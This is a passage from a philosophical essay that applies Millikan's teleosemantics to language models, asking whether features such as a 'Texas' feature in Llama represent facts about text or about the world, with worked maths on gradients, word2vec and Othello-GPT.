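Both measurements are necessary because features with similar inputs can have opposite effects. Arora and colleagues often found pairs of features that responded to the same words, but one made a token more likely and the other less likely. Someone who looked only at what activates the two features would give them the same label. On Millikan's theory, the features may well differ in content, because content depends on what the consumer does with a signal.

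People also seem to find it harder to describe what a feature does than what activates it. Arora and colleagues asked an expert to describe eight groups of features from the Dallas circuit in Llama, then tested how well a language model could predict the features' measured behaviour from the descriptions. The average correlation was 0.78 for inputs and 0.65 for outputs. Descriptions written by a language model scored 0.77 for inputs and 0.81 for outputs. Human labels such as "Texas" may therefore be a more reliable guide to the producer's side than to the consumer's.

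In the same study, the researchers turned off whole groups in the Dallas circuit. Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Without a group labelled "Dallas Texas", that probability fell to 52.7%, and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. When the researchers instead turned off a group related to the names of capital cities, the model's top answer became "Texas", at 93.4%.

The "Texas" answer suggests that one piece of information serves more than one purpose. Later layers use it to produce "Austin" when the group for capitals is working, but it leads to "Texas" without that group. The Texas feature's content, like that of the belief about the umbrella, should be something that helps explain its success in all its regular uses.

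### Did training fit the parts to each other?

The gradient formulas suggest that the parts of a network also meet Millikan's condition that producer and consumer came to work together through selection or learning. We have seen that the adjustment to a feature depends on $u_v$, which reflects how the head reads it. If we treat $u_v$ itself as adjustable, its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_v} = a\,(p_v - y_v)$$

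How training changes the head's reading of a feature depends on $a$, the strength of the feature. If the feature is inactive on a text, training on that text doesn't change how the head reads it. If the feature is active and the next word is "Austin", training makes the feature count more towards "Austin" and less towards the alternatives. The feature and the head therefore each change depending on the other's current state. The same is true of a later layer that reads the feature, although the formulas are longer.

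Training adjusts all parts of a network to lower the same loss, so the producer and consumer also share a goal more completely than most animals do. A beaver might gain from sending its neighbours into the water with a false alarm, but the parts of a network have no separate offspring that could benefit.

Some philosophers would deny that this is selection, because nothing in the network makes copies of itself. Whether that matters depends on whether we accept a proposal like Garson's. A less familiar worry is that natural selection preserves variants that have done better than others, whereas gradient descent calculates which small change *would* do better and makes it, so no improved version of the feature has to appear and succeed first.

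This difference probably does not prevent training from giving features functions, because a feature's past effects still help explain why training kept it. In the numerical example, training strengthened this feature because the feature raised the logit of "Austin" on a text where "Austin" came next. Later, when the average gradient is close to zero, the weights stay roughly the same because training would reverse any harmful change. A philosopher who thinks functions require competition between variants will still disagree, but anyone who accepts that learning within a single brain can create functions has little reason to deny that training can too.

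### Is the consumer too passive?

Another objection is that the conditions are too easy to meet. When the blood becomes too concentrated, the brain releases the hormone vasopressin, and the kidneys respond by retaining more water. The two organs evolved to work together, so the hormone seems to have both a producer and a consumer. Yet it is odd to say that vasopressin represents the state of the blood, because a purely causal account seems to explain the whole process. If the Texas feature is like vasopressin, the view that it has no content becomes more plausible.

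One response is to require a more active consumer, with separate parts for registering the signal and generating the behaviour. Ants that rush towards the source of an alarm chemical meet this condition, because they turn and run on many other occasions too. The kidneys do not, because the mechanism that responds to the hormone is part of the mechanism that retains water.

The prediction head does badly on this test. It multiplies a vector by a matrix and applies softmax, and registering a feature is part of the same operation that generates the probabilities. Later layers do better, at least if the behaviour is answering "Austin". The components that read the Texas feature are distinct from the "say Austin" features and the head, which can produce the same answer without the Texas feature, for example through the shortcut from Dallas to Austin. But if we count the activation of "say Austin"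 as the behaviour, registering and generating may again be a single step. In the brain, too, it is often unclear which effect of an internal state to count as behaviour.

### One layer in both roles

In a network with dozens of layers, if layers are producers or consumers at all, most must be both. A middle layer reads the Texas feature and helps make the "say Austin" features, which the head then reads. Millikan's theory allows this, because "producer" and "consumer" are roles that a mechanism has in relation to a particular representation. For example, a bee that watches a dance consumes the dance and produces a mark on its inner map.

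In a language model, the weights that produce a feature are usually different from the weights that consume it, even when both sets belong to layers that do many other things. The weights that determine when the feature is active are its producer, or the last part of it, and the weights through which later components respond to it belong to its consumers. This counts against a stronger form of the worry, that a network has no separate devices to play the two roles, which critics have raised about the brain because the same region often seems to produce and use a representation. The exception is a model like the one in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, in which one matrix does both jobs but at different stages of the calculation, turning tokens into vectors at the start and reading the final vector at the end.

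Many later layers can read the same feature, as can many later positions through attention, so we should expect the Texas feature to have several consumers. The most important are probably the components in later layers that combine it with the request for a capital. The head mainly reads what those components produce. Pre-training preserved all these consumers because they help predict tokens, but this leaves open whether an intermediate consumer could help only by relying on a fact about Texas.

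## The case for textual content

Defenders of textual content think that no mechanism in a pre-trained model relies on a fact about Texas in the way Millikan's rule requires. The best-known argument for a similar view concerns contact with the world. In a thought experiment that Williams retells, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine two English speakers on separate desert islands who communicate by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually breaks the cable and answers one of the speakers itself. Its replies about coconuts may be sensible, but it cannot connect the signal "coconut" with coconuts.

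Indirect contact with the world is easy to get, though. Nobody alive has met Aristotle, but we can think about him because a long chain of texts leads back to him. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, attributes this reply to Coelho Mollo and Millière, who point out that the text in a training corpus also has causes in the world. So a teleosemantic argument for textual content has to show that only text ever determined whether the mechanisms that read a model's features succeeded.

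### Text screens off the world

For a model that has had only pre-training, the argument goes like this:

1. Training kept or changed the mechanisms that read a feature only according to how well they helped to predict tokens.
2. Given the text and the current weights, the state of the world makes no further difference to any weight update.
3. So a fact about the world can help explain a successful prediction only by helping to explain the text.
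4. A feature's content is the condition that figures in the most proximate explanation of its consumer's success, and the causes of that condition are not part of the content.
5. So the content of a feature is a condition on text.

The first premise depends on the assumption that the parts of a model get their functions from its training history. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* rejects that assumption and appeals instead to the purposes of designers and users. Anyone who accepts the assumption can derive the premise from how pre-training works.

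The second premise is also secure. In its simplest form, an update replaces the weights $\theta$ with new weights

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x)$$

where $x$ is the training text, $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the step size. There is no term for the state of the world. Suppose that a training page gives Austin as the capital of Texas, but Texas had secretly moved its capital to Houston an hour before someone wrote the page. The update is exactly what it would have been without the move. If instead the capital stays where it is and the writer types "Houston" by mistake, the update changes. Philosophers describe this by saying that the text screens off the world from the update: once we know the text, knowing the facts as well would not help us to calculate what training does.

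Millikan's theory does not require a guarantee that representations will succeed, as the beavers' false alarms show. Content depends on what explains the successes, however many failures there were. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) argues that nothing guarantees that a model stays in a representational relation to the world, because people can freely alter both the training text and the ratings they give its answers. On Millikan's theory, the lack of a guarantee does not show that the model fails to represent the world.

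The difficult step is therefore the move from 3 to 5. Both sides accept that people write "Austin" partly because Austin is the capital. On the textual view, this fact explains why "Austin" was the right token, but once we have the token, we don't need the fact to explain why the prediction succeeded. Similarly, we don't need to know which pond a fly hatched in to explain how eating it fed the frog. Critics reply that a list of tokens does not explain why a mechanism inside the model worked across so many different sentences.

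### The frog has a second route to the fly

The contrast with the frog shows why the argument has some force. A fly and a pellet can produce the same retinal image, but only the fly feeds the frog. The fly affects the frog through its eye, by reflecting light, and separately through its stomach, by supplying nutrients.

During pre-training, Texas affects a language model only through text. It affects the text the model takes as input and the token against which the algorithm scores the model's prediction.

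On the textual view, a state such as the Texas feature can be about something outside the network, and it can be wrong, so it is unlike a frog's signal about its own retina. Suppose we keep the text the model has already read the same and change only the next token. If the model gives "Austin" a probability of 0.5 and "Houston" 0.3, its loss is 0.69 when the next token is "Austin" and 1.20 when it is "Houston". The next token plays the same role for the model as the fly does for the frog, because it determines whether the response succeeded and the producer had no access to it in advance.

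| | Frog | Language model in pre-training, on the textual view |
|---|---|---|
| What the producer receives | Light | The text so far |
| What decides success | Whether there is food where the tongue lands | Which token comes next |
| What lies further back | The pond where the fly's larva hatched | Texas and its capital |

A more sweeping response is that teleosemantics doesn't suit language models at all. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, argues that the theory became credible by explaining organisms without language, which evolution selected for things like feeding and fleeing, and that it loses its explanatory force when selection is for linguistic adequacy. If that were right, it would undermine the case for textual content as well as worldly content, because both rely on the theory. The comparison in the table suggests that the theory can be applied to a text predictor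 fairly easily, even if its answer may disappoint people who hoped for worldly content.

### If Warsaw stopped being the capital

In Williams's example, Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, and a model keeps answering "Warsaw". The model fails if its task is to name capitals, but succeeds if its task is to give the most likely next token. To decide which task the model has, Williams asks which outcomes stabilised its dispositions. In pre-training, the probability of words given the words before them drives the updates, not their truth.

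We can go a step further and ask what would happen if pre-training continued after the move. Suppose that 95% of new passages still say "Warsaw" and 5% say "Kraków", and compare two models. One matches the text and gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.95 and "Kraków" 0.05. The other somehow matches the new facts and reverses these numbers. Their average losses are

$$-(0.95\ln 0.95 + 0.05\ln 0.05) \approx 0.20$$

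$$-(0.95\ln 0.05 + 0.05\ln 0.95) \approx 2.85$$

Training would leave the first model roughly as it was and push the second back towards "Warsaw", even though the second is right about geography. So training does not seem to give a model the function of being right about geography.

*Are language models rational?* (2024) turns this into a general claim that the standard of correctness for a language model's internal states is how well they help it learn its data. Even if the language model contains a world model, the states in that world model are therefore not flawed simply because they are false. The paper uses this claim to argue that the states aren't beliefs, but leaves open that they might still represent the world. Millikan's theory leaves little room for that possibility, because it holds that a descriptive state about the world is wrong when the world is not as the state describes.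 A state that no fact about the world could make incorrect would therefore have no content about the world.

I doubt that the Warsaw case establishes that claim, for two reasons. First, Williams's conclusion is about the task of the whole model, and he says that this does not settle what its intermediate steps correspond to. A model could represent the real capital at one stage and allow for common mistakes about it at a later one.

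The second reason is that, on Millikan's theory, content depends on the occasions that kept a mechanism in existence, and Warsaw was the capital on all of those occasions. If someone moved a colony of frogs to a laboratory and fed them whenever they snapped at pellets, that would not mean the frogs' signals had been about pellets all along. Likewise, what would count as a good prediction after the Polish government moved cannot determine what explained good predictions before the move. A defender of textual content does better to cite passages that were in the training text, such as those that repeat a common misconception. Predicting those passages correctly meant predicting false statements while the mechanisms were still forming.

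### A language about nothing

Grindrod imagines a sophisticated artificial language in which no expression refers to anything or bears any other relation to the world. A model trained on a large body of text in this language would plausibly become very good at predicting its tokens, and could produce new text with the same patterns. None of its features could have worldly content, because the text isn't about anything in the world. Yet the model would undergo the same kind of training as an ordinary model.

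The example shows that success at predicting tokens is not enough for worldly content, but it may not show anything about a model trained on English. A laboratory could raise an animal using electric rewards and never food as a reward. The animal might have the same kind of learning mechanisms as its wild relatives, but we would not infer from this that the wild ones have no states about food.

The case is clearer if the meaningless corpus matches an English corpus token for token by coincidence. If the two models start from the same weights and train on their texts in the same order, they go through identical updates and end up with identical weights. Someone who accepts the five-step argument will conclude that their features have the same contents, which must be textual. A follower of Millikan can disagree, because on her theory two physically identical things may differ in content if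 their histories differ, as a person and their molecular double do. This leads to the same question as the five-step argument, of whether the relevant history includes only the text or also the reasons why the text was as it was.

### Butlin on what a predictor needs

The philosopher Patrick Butlin defended textual content in 2021 by asking what information a system needs to do its job. A chatbot that diagnoses illnesses has to track its user's symptoms, so it would probably have states about rashes and headaches even if it received only text. The job of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was to continue a text in a likely way, which required information about which words occur and in what order. Butlin concluded that GPT-3 could represent the word "rash" but not rashes.

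One objection is that GPT-3 answered 64.3% of the questions on one trivia test correctly without any supporting context, which might suggest that it represents facts about the world and not just about text. Butlin replied that likely sequences of words correlate with facts. A model can name Richard I as the king before John by representing that John succeeded him, or just by representing that sentences to this effect are common. Butlin preferred the second explanation, partly because a model like GPT-3 could be expected to repeat popular misconceptions.

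Grindrod agrees that pre-training does not give a model's states a world-involving function, although he thinks the model's words can be meaningful for other reasons. He notes that Butlin has since modified his position. Millière and Buckner are more guarded, saying that next-token prediction, on the face of it, is not suited to giving internal states such a function.

The 2021 argument has two weaknesses. First, as Butlin acknowledged, what a task requires is an uncertain guide to how a particular system performs it. Someone who could walk to the station by following a memorised series of turns might still be using a map. Second, "sentences like this are common" is too simple an account of some models. The California swap suggests that the model combines separate pieces of information and does not only register which whole sentences are common. Each piece might still be about text, but then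 we need to specify what each one represents about text.

### How word2vec makes a vector

That is easiest to do for word vectors, because the prediction is made directly from the vector. The older way to make a word vector is to count nearby words. A vector for "dog" might contain one number for how often "bark" occurs nearby, another for how often "lead" does, and so on. In 2013 Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues introduced word2vec, which trains a small neural network to predict words from their neighbours and then keeps some of its weights as the vectors. Grindrod reports that these vectors did better than count-based ones on tests of similarity in meaning, with fewer numbers per word.

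One form of word2vec, skip-gram, takes a word and predicts its neighbours. It usually comes with a shortcut, negative sampling, that avoids computing a probability for every word in the vocabulary:

1. The algorithm goes through the text and pairs each word with each of its near neighbours.
2. For every real pair it makes $k$ fake ones, by keeping the word and drawing a neighbour at random. Common words come up more often in the draw.
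3. Every word has two vectors, a word vector $\mathbf{w}$ for when it is the first member of a pair and a context vector $\mathbf{c}$ for when it is the second. The algorithm multiplies the two vectors of a pair to get a score, $s = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c}$, and converts the score into a probability that the pair is real, $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$.
4. It adjusts the vectors to raise this probability for real pairs and lower it for fake ones.

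We can work out where this leads. Let $P(w,c)$ be the proportion of real pairs that consist of word $w$ and neighbour $c$, and let $P(w)$ and $P(c)$ be the proportions in which each occurs in its own position. Fake pairs of the same two words then turn up at a rate of $k\,P(w)P(c)$. For this pair, training tries to maximise

$$P(w,c)\ln\sigma(s) + k\,P(w)P(c)\ln\sigma(-s)$$

The derivative with respect to $s$ is zero when

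$$P(w,c)\,\bigl(1-\sigma(s)\bigr) = k\,P(w)P(c)\,\sigma(s)$$

Because $\sigma(s)/(1-\sigma(s)) = e^s$, this gives

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c} = \ln\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)P(c)} - \ln k$$

The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information of the two words. It is zero if they occur together as often as they would by chance, positive if they occur together more often, and negative if less often. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2014 that skip-gram implicitly computes this quantity.

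Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Dallas" is the word in 1% of pairs, "Texas" is the neighbour in 2%, and the two occur together in 0.1%. With $k = 2$, the product of their vectors should be

$$\ln\frac{0.001}{0.01 \times 0.02} - \ln 2 = \ln 5 - \ln 2 \approx 0.92$$

Counting gives the same result. In a million real pairs, "Dallas" and "Texas" occur together 1,000 times. In the two million fake pairs, they occur together about 400 times. The chance that an occurrence of this pair is real is therefore 1,000 out of 1,400, or about 0.71, and $\sigma(0.92)$ is also about 0.71.

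In practice the match is approximate. A few hundred numbers per word can't fit every pair in a large vocabulary exactly. The usual version of the algorithm also draws rare words somewhat more often than their frequency warrants, which changes the formula slightly.

### What a word vector is about

The consumer of a word vector is the step that multiplies it by a context vector and estimates whether the pair is real. This step does its job when it gives high probabilities to real pairs and low ones to fakes. It can do so systematically only if the products match the strength of association between words in the text. By Millikan's rule, then, the "Dallas" vector represents how much more or less often than chance each possible neighbour occurs near "Dallas". The city's location affects these frequencies only through what people write.

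Mallory reaches the same verdict about a single algorithm in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*. An earlier talk by Mallory with the same title was about word2vec, a relatively simple place to start, with no attention or fine-tuning. The verdict is unlikely to depend on the choice of algorithm since, as *Don't Blame Distributional Semantics if it can't do Entailment* (2019) observes, vectors made by counting and by prediction both encode abstractions over the distribution of words in a dataset.

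Mallory also classifies word vectors as pushmi-pullyu representations, which describe and direct at once. In skip-gram, the "Dallas" vector describes which words tend to appear near "Dallas", and it presumably also directs the scoring step to treat "Texas" as a likely neighbour.

The individual numbers in a vector do not have contents of this kind. If we rotate all the word vectors and context vectors in the same way, every number may change, but the dot product of each word vector with each context vector stays the same, and so does the scoring. A single number is significant only relative to the context vectors that the consumer multiplies it by, as we would expect from Millikan's emphasis on consumers.

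A *direction* in the space of vectors is another matter, and Mallory distinguishes the content of a vector from the contents of its features. The best-known example of a meaningful direction comes from Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, who found that "man" differs from "woman" in roughly the same direction and by the same distance as "king" differs from "queen". The skip-gram formula suggests what such a difference says. If we subtract the "king" vector from the "queen" vector and multiply the result by the context vector for a neighbour $c$, the term for the overall frequency of $c$ and the term for $k$ both cancel:

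$$(\mathbf{w}_{\text{queen}} - \mathbf{w}_{\text{king}})\cdot\mathbf{c} = \ln\frac{P(c \mid \text{queen})}{P(c \mid \text{king})}$$

If "she" is four times as common near "queen" as near "king", the log of that ratio is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. If "she" is also about four times as common near "woman" as near "man", and the ratios for other neighbouring words are similar across the two pairs, then the vector difference between "queen" and "king" will be nearly parallel to the one between "woman" and "man". The direction they share therefore describes a contrast in contexts that is common to many pairs of words, while the "queen" vector describes the contexts of one word.

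Mallory claims that word vectors meet Millikan's conditions for iconic representation, because transformations between vectors correspond to transformations of what they represent. For example, moving a vector in the "queen minus king" direction changes the contexts it describes in a regular way, much as turning a bee's dance by ten degrees turns the direction it represents.

Grindrod uses the same finding for a different purpose, arguing that analysing the statistics of a text can uncover hidden variables behind them. These may include properties of meaning, such as being a feminine noun, which nobody marked in the training text. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that word vectors can reflect only raw counts. But it doesn't show that the vectors represent anything outside language, because a property of the word "queen" is not a property of queens. The scoring step would also have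 done just as well whatever caused the difference in neighbours.

### What carries over to a transformer

Modern language models are transformers, networks built around attention. The part of a transformer that most resembles word2vec is the prediction head, which also works by multiplying vectors. If training brought the loss as low as it could go, the logits would satisfy

$$z_v = \ln P(v \mid \text{context}) + \text{constant}$$

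where the constant is the same for every token $v$. The final vector plays the role of the word vector, and the rows of the unembedding matrix play the role of the context vectors. So the case for textual content is nearly as strong for the final vector as for word2vec, since the head's success depends directly on how probable each token is.

Grindrod sees continuity throughout the network because a transformer starts from word vectors and modifies them according to their context, which consists only of other word vectors. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* likewise takes the features of pre-trained models to represent co-occurrence statistics.

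A word2vec vector is the same wherever the word occurs, so "bank" has one vector for both rivers and finance, and that vector can describe only the word in general. A transformer's vectors depend on the passage. The Texas feature is active for some sentences and not for others, so if it describes anything, it describes something about the current sentence.

We can count how often "Texas" occurs near "Dallas", but most long passages occur only once, and a user may type one that has never occurred before. For such a passage, $P(v \mid \text{context})$ has to be something like how writers *would* tend to continue it, or how often a token follows passages that are similar in the relevant respects, rather than a frequency in the training text. A defender of textual content must then say which respects are relevant. If the only good answer were "passages about a place in the same state", the account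 would mention states and not only text.

The most important difference is that the scoring step uses a word2vec vector directly, whereas the main consumers of the Texas feature are later layers that combine it with other features. Mallory's result about word vectors cannot simply be extended to these layers, because they have functions of their own, even though training kept them for their effect on prediction. It may not even be obvious which items in the network are the representations. In *Formats of Representation in Large Language Models* (abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers' work), Mallory argues that a transformer contains more than one kind of vehicle, or thing that carries content.

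### Three versions of textual content

"About text" can mean at least three things. Consider one of the "say Austin" features, which raise the probability of "Austin", on a passage from a novel in which a character is about to name the capital of Texas:

| Version | What the feature says or directs | The novel continues "Austin" | The novel continues "Houston" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | "Austin" comes next | Correct | Mistaken |
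| Statistical | "Austin" often comes next after text like this | Correct | Correct |
| Directive | Make "Austin" probable | Fulfilled if the head does so | Fulfilled if the head does so |

The prediction version is closest to the frog case because each occasion has its own success or failure. On the passage that continues with "Houston", the gradient weakens the feature, as one might expect if the feature were wrong. But a network can have features for "Austin" and "Houston" active at the same time. On the prediction version, these features would contradict each other, so at least one would be wrong whenever this happened, even though dividing the probability between the two tokens may be the right response to an uncertain passage.

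The statistical version avoids this problem, since "Austin" and "Houston" can both be fairly common continuations. It also fits how the loss works. As in the Warsaw calculation, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token follows. A single surprising token does not show that a probability of 0.8 was wrong.

The statistical version has the weakness that oxygen illustrated in the frog's case. That "Austin" often follows questions about the capital of Texas is a standing fact about English text, true whether or not the feature is active. Whether the present text is of that kind does vary from one occasion to the next. The statistical version must therefore be partly about the text the model has already read, which leaves open what makes one text "like" another.

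A finished chatbot writes "Austin" partly because of this feature, which gives the directive version some appeal, though it has to be stated carefully. In pre-training, the next token is already fixed by the corpus, and the network only assigns probabilities. Pre-training can therefore give a feature the function of making "Austin" probable but not, strictly speaking, the function of outputting the word. Training that rewards a model for text it has produced could add that function. The directive version can also be combined with either of the others, as in a pushmi-pullyu representation.

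All three versions concern particular tokens, but textual content can also include grammatical structure. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model has to prefer "are" to "is", although the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which removing information about grammatical number from a model's activity made the model worse at subject-verb agreement. They conclude that next-token prediction puts strong pressure on models to track the grammatical roles of words, and they regard this tracking as a function that stays within language.

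A defender of textual content can welcome such results, because whether a subject is plural is still a fact about text. But that fact belongs to the structure of the sentence, not to any single token, and the model has to work it out from the words. If a feature can be about a plural subject because getting the subject right helps the model predict the verb, the defender needs a further argument to show that another feature can't be about a state when getting the state right helps the model predict its capital.

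## The case for worldly content from prediction alone

Identifying the right state helps a model predict its capital, and defenders of worldly content think this may be enough for a feature to represent the state. They accept that the next token determines whether a prediction succeeds, but deny that it fully explains why.

### Screening off proves too much

The textual argument relies on the fact that once we know the training text, the state of the world makes no further difference to any weight update. Similarly, once we know how many offspring each frog left and which genes those offspring inherited, the location of the flies makes no further difference to how common each gene is in the next generation, yet nobody concludes from this that the frog's signal is about offspring.

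The same reasoning would rule out content about text as well. Two different texts that produced the same gradient would lead to the same update, so the gradient screens off even the next token from the update. If features represented only whatever screens off everything earlier in the causal chain, they would represent gradients. Anyone who thinks features are about text therefore needs another reason to stop at the token. The obvious one is that a prediction has to match the token to succeed, just as the frog's tongue has to reach the fly.

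Defenders of worldly content instead compare a good prediction to the frog's meal, and the lower loss to its extra descendants. The good prediction still needs an explanation, which may be that the state in question was Texas.

The textual answer looks better for a "say Austin" feature. Making "Austin" more probable works if "Austin" comes next, and we can explain this without mentioning Texas.

The Texas feature is different because it can help predict many tokens. Depending on the rest of the sentence, it might help the model predict "Austin", the name of a governor or part of a telephone number. A Normal explanation covers the past occasions in general. The fact that the state in question was Texas would explain why the same feature was useful each time, whereas a list of the thousands of tokens that came next would not.

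Coelho Mollo and Millière give a reason to expect training to produce such features. The same situation can be described in many ways, so a network can save weights by representing the hidden factors behind the text instead of memorising sequences. Suppose a model has to learn, for each of 1,000 American cities, 20 facts about the city's state, such as its capital and governor. Storing the facts separately for each city takes 20,000 associations. Storing each city's state, and then 20 facts for each of the 50 states, takes only 2,000.

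They support this with a result about compression. With logarithms to base 2, the loss on a token is the number of bits an ideal code would need for it, so a token takes one bit if the model gave it a probability of 1/2 and three bits if it gave 1/8. A model that predicts text better can therefore compress it better. They argue that when structured processes have generated the text, the most efficient compression follows the causal structure of those processes.

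This argument explains why a network might represent the causes of a text and not just its words. Those causes include the writer's beliefs as well as the facts, and the argument doesn't establish which of these the network represents.

### Why common false beliefs matter

Unlike people's beliefs about state capitals, which are nearly always true, popular misconceptions are false. Vikings did not wear horned helmets, but many stories and descriptions of costumes give them horns. A mechanism that linked Vikings with horns would have improved a model's predictions of such passages. It would have helped because writers picture Vikings with horned helmets, not because Vikings wore them.

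The model predicts "horned" by a reliable method, so a defender of worldly content should not dismiss these successes as lucky, like that of a frog that snaps at a pellet and happens to catch a passing fly. The model seems to succeed for the same reason as when it predicts "Austin", because people have a certain view of the subject and write accordingly. This explanation covers both true and false beliefs. If generality is a reason not to stop at individual tokens, it is also a reason to prefer content about human belief.

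One reply is that the Texas feature has its own history, in which the writers' relevant beliefs were nearly always true. The facts also explain why the writers agreed. If a thousand people who have never met all say that Dallas is in Texas, that is probably because it is. But a single pond might explain why flies keep appearing all over a meadow without the frogs' signals being about the pond. Likewise, the location of Dallas seems to be part of a fuller explanation of the model's success, not the most proximate one.

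Oregon, whose capital is Salem, also has a city called Dallas. If a resident of that city writes about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the right continuation is probably "Salem", and the Texas feature is unhelpful even though the word "Dallas" is the same. The feature's usefulness depends on which city the writer means, so the proximate explanation has to include more than a simple association between the words "Dallas" and "Texas".

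Content about belief has problems of its own. Novelists and liars write things they don't believe, so the feature's content would have to be something like "the writer is treating the state in question as Texas". And once the text is fixed, the writer's beliefs make no more difference to the weight update than geography does. Anyone who prefers this content has to let the explanation go beyond the token and then give a reason to stop at the writer. A fairly good reason is that people would write different things if their beliefs about Dallas changed while the city stayed where it was, but the same things if the city changed states and nobody's beliefs changed.

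The appeal to deeper explanations gives good reason to think that some features are about more than particular tokens, but weaker reason to think that they are about the world. What writers treat as true explains the same successes and is closer to the prediction.

### A worldly job inside a textual task

A model's overall task could be textual even if some of its steps are not. Later layers use the Texas feature to compute the capital, and the head turns the result into a probability. If the function of those layers is to get the capital right, they can perform it in the Normal way only if the feature matches the actual state, so the feature would have worldly content.

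A part's function often differs from the outcome that explains why selection kept it. Hearts exist because they helped animals survive, but their function is to pump blood. If a lion catches an animal whose heart is pumping well, the heart has still done its job. Similarly, a layer might correctly identify the capital of Texas in a passage whose writer mistakenly puts "Houston" next. The model's prediction would be poor, but perhaps the layer would have done its job.

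The question is whether the later layers' job is to find capitals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rival to the etiological account, the systemic theory, on which a part's function is its contribution to some complex activity of the whole system. An engineer who analysed the Dallas sentence this way could reasonably say that the later layers find the capital, or that they find the word that goes with "Texas" as "Sacramento" goes with "California". On the etiological account, the correct description is the one that names the effect that explains why training kept the layers. Training kept them because they made the right tokens more probable, and both descriptions were true on nearly all the relevant occasions.

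The comparison with the heart also has a weakness. We can describe the heart's pumping without mentioning survival. A similar description of the later layers' immediate effect is that they activate "say Austin" when the Texas feature and the request for a capital are both active, which mentions neither the world nor the text. To call "say Austin" the *right* output, we have to consider the output head, which succeeds if "Austin" comes next. A bee's mark on its inner map depends on later steps in the same way, but those steps end with the bee reaching nectar, while the steps in pre-training end with a token.

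The argument would be stronger if the network used the same step to predict people who write very different things. A step that finds a country's capital, for example, would help predict an honest writer, who will name the capital, and a teacher who has just quoted a pupil's wrong answer and will probably correct it. It would also help predict a liar, who will name some other city, because the model could make the capital less probable. The step's function would then be fairly independent of any particular token, but not of human belief, because finding the city that well-informed people accept as the capital would work just as well.

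Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a broader objection, that language models cannot represent the world because developers train them only to predict the next word. They connect it with the description of these models as "stochastic parrots", systems that repeat statistical patterns without understanding them. They make four replies:

- Human cognition also involves a great deal of pattern recognition and statistical learning, so the objection threatens to show that people don't understand anything either.
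- Representing the world could be an efficient means of predicting words. To predict a physics textbook, for example, it would help to have some grasp of physics.
- Models have abilities that were not explicitly part of their training objective, such as learning a new task from a few examples in the prompt.
- Research on the insides of models has found structured representations, which are hard to reconcile with mere parroting.

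The second reply matters most for Millikan's theory, and Goldstein and Levinstein put it in teleosemantic terms, arguing that training a model to predict words could select for an ability to track the world. That possibility defeats the objection as stated, but it doesn't show that training has selected for that ability, since a model that tracked only what physicists write would predict the textbook equally well.

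New abilities are weaker evidence on an etiological account, because a mechanism gets no function from an effect that played no part in its history. Learning from examples in the prompt probably did play a part in that history, since ordinary text contains many lists and worked exercises. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that such examples can give a model a temporary worldly task, such as matching colour names to numerical codes, and they cite evidence that the network processes the examples in a way that resembles training. However, the weights stay the same throughout, so although the examples may show the model what kind of answer to give, nothing keeps or discards a mechanism according to whether its answers are true.

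### The argument from games

Coelho Mollo and Millière think the best evidence that pre-training can produce worldly functions comes from board games. Researchers trained a network called Othello-GPT only to predict moves in Othello, and found internal states that correspond to the pieces on the board. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that these states developed because they helped the network predict legal moves. The function of the states is therefore to carry information about the board, and whether they are correct depends on the actual position.

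Coelho Mollo and Millière regard games as a special case because a game has a fixed set of pieces and explicit rules about which moves are legal. Ordinary text is much messier, so they expect pre-training to have this effect only in limited domains. In a later post on the Brains Blog, they again make the claim tentatively and say it is most plausible where formal rules constrain the text.

Othello gives good reason to think that more than the next token can explain a model's success. Suppose that a position has eight legal moves and that a computer generates the game by choosing among them at random. The best a model can do is give each move a probability of 1/8, for a loss of $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$. If it can't distinguish these moves from eight illegal ones and spreads its probability evenly over all sixteen, its loss rises to $\ln 16 \approx 2.77$. In both cases the loss is the same whichever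 legal move comes next, so the difference between the good prediction and the poor one depends on which moves are legal, which in turn depends on the position.

But the position probably isn't part of the world in the relevant sense. Anyone who has the list of moves and knows the rules can work out what is on every square. The position therefore can't change while the list stays the same, whereas Dallas could become part of another state without any change in the text a model has read. The game doesn't even require a physical board. Goldstein and Levinstein remark that the rules of Othello are essentially a kind of language, in which some moves are grammatical and others are not. If so, a feature for a black disc resembles a feature for a plural subject, since both represent more than individual tokens but could still be about the structure of the text.

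### Recorded senses and predictive brains

Systems other than language models also learn by prediction. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a dataset, the sensorigraph, that records people's sensory and motor signals as they interact with the world. A network they call the S-model trains on sequences from the sensorigraph, much as a language model trains on sequences of tokens. The sensorigraph contains far more information than text does about how objects behave and what happens when people act on them.

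They argue that the S-model could still fail to represent the world. Like a language model, it has only data that came from people's own dealings with the world. The two differ in degree, by how much information about the world their data contain. The textual argument can also be adapted to the S-model. Only the next recorded signal determines each change to its weights, so its states would be about signals and not about chairs or trees.

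Philosophers such as Andy Clark and Jakob Hohwy have defended predictive theories of the brain, which hold that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and adjusts itself to reduce the errors. If these theories are right, the next signal from the retina has much the same role in the brain as the next token has in a language model. But if a system that learns by predicting its input could represent only that input, people would see activity in their own eyes and not chairs. People do see chairs, so a defender of worldly content can conclude that something is wrong with the principle.

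The best answer is that prediction in animals serves action. A frog that stayed in a dark burrow could predict its visual input almost perfectly, but it would starve. Good predictions helped brains persist because animals used them to find food and avoid predators. The mechanisms that guide these actions are consumers, and their success depends on things outside the animal.

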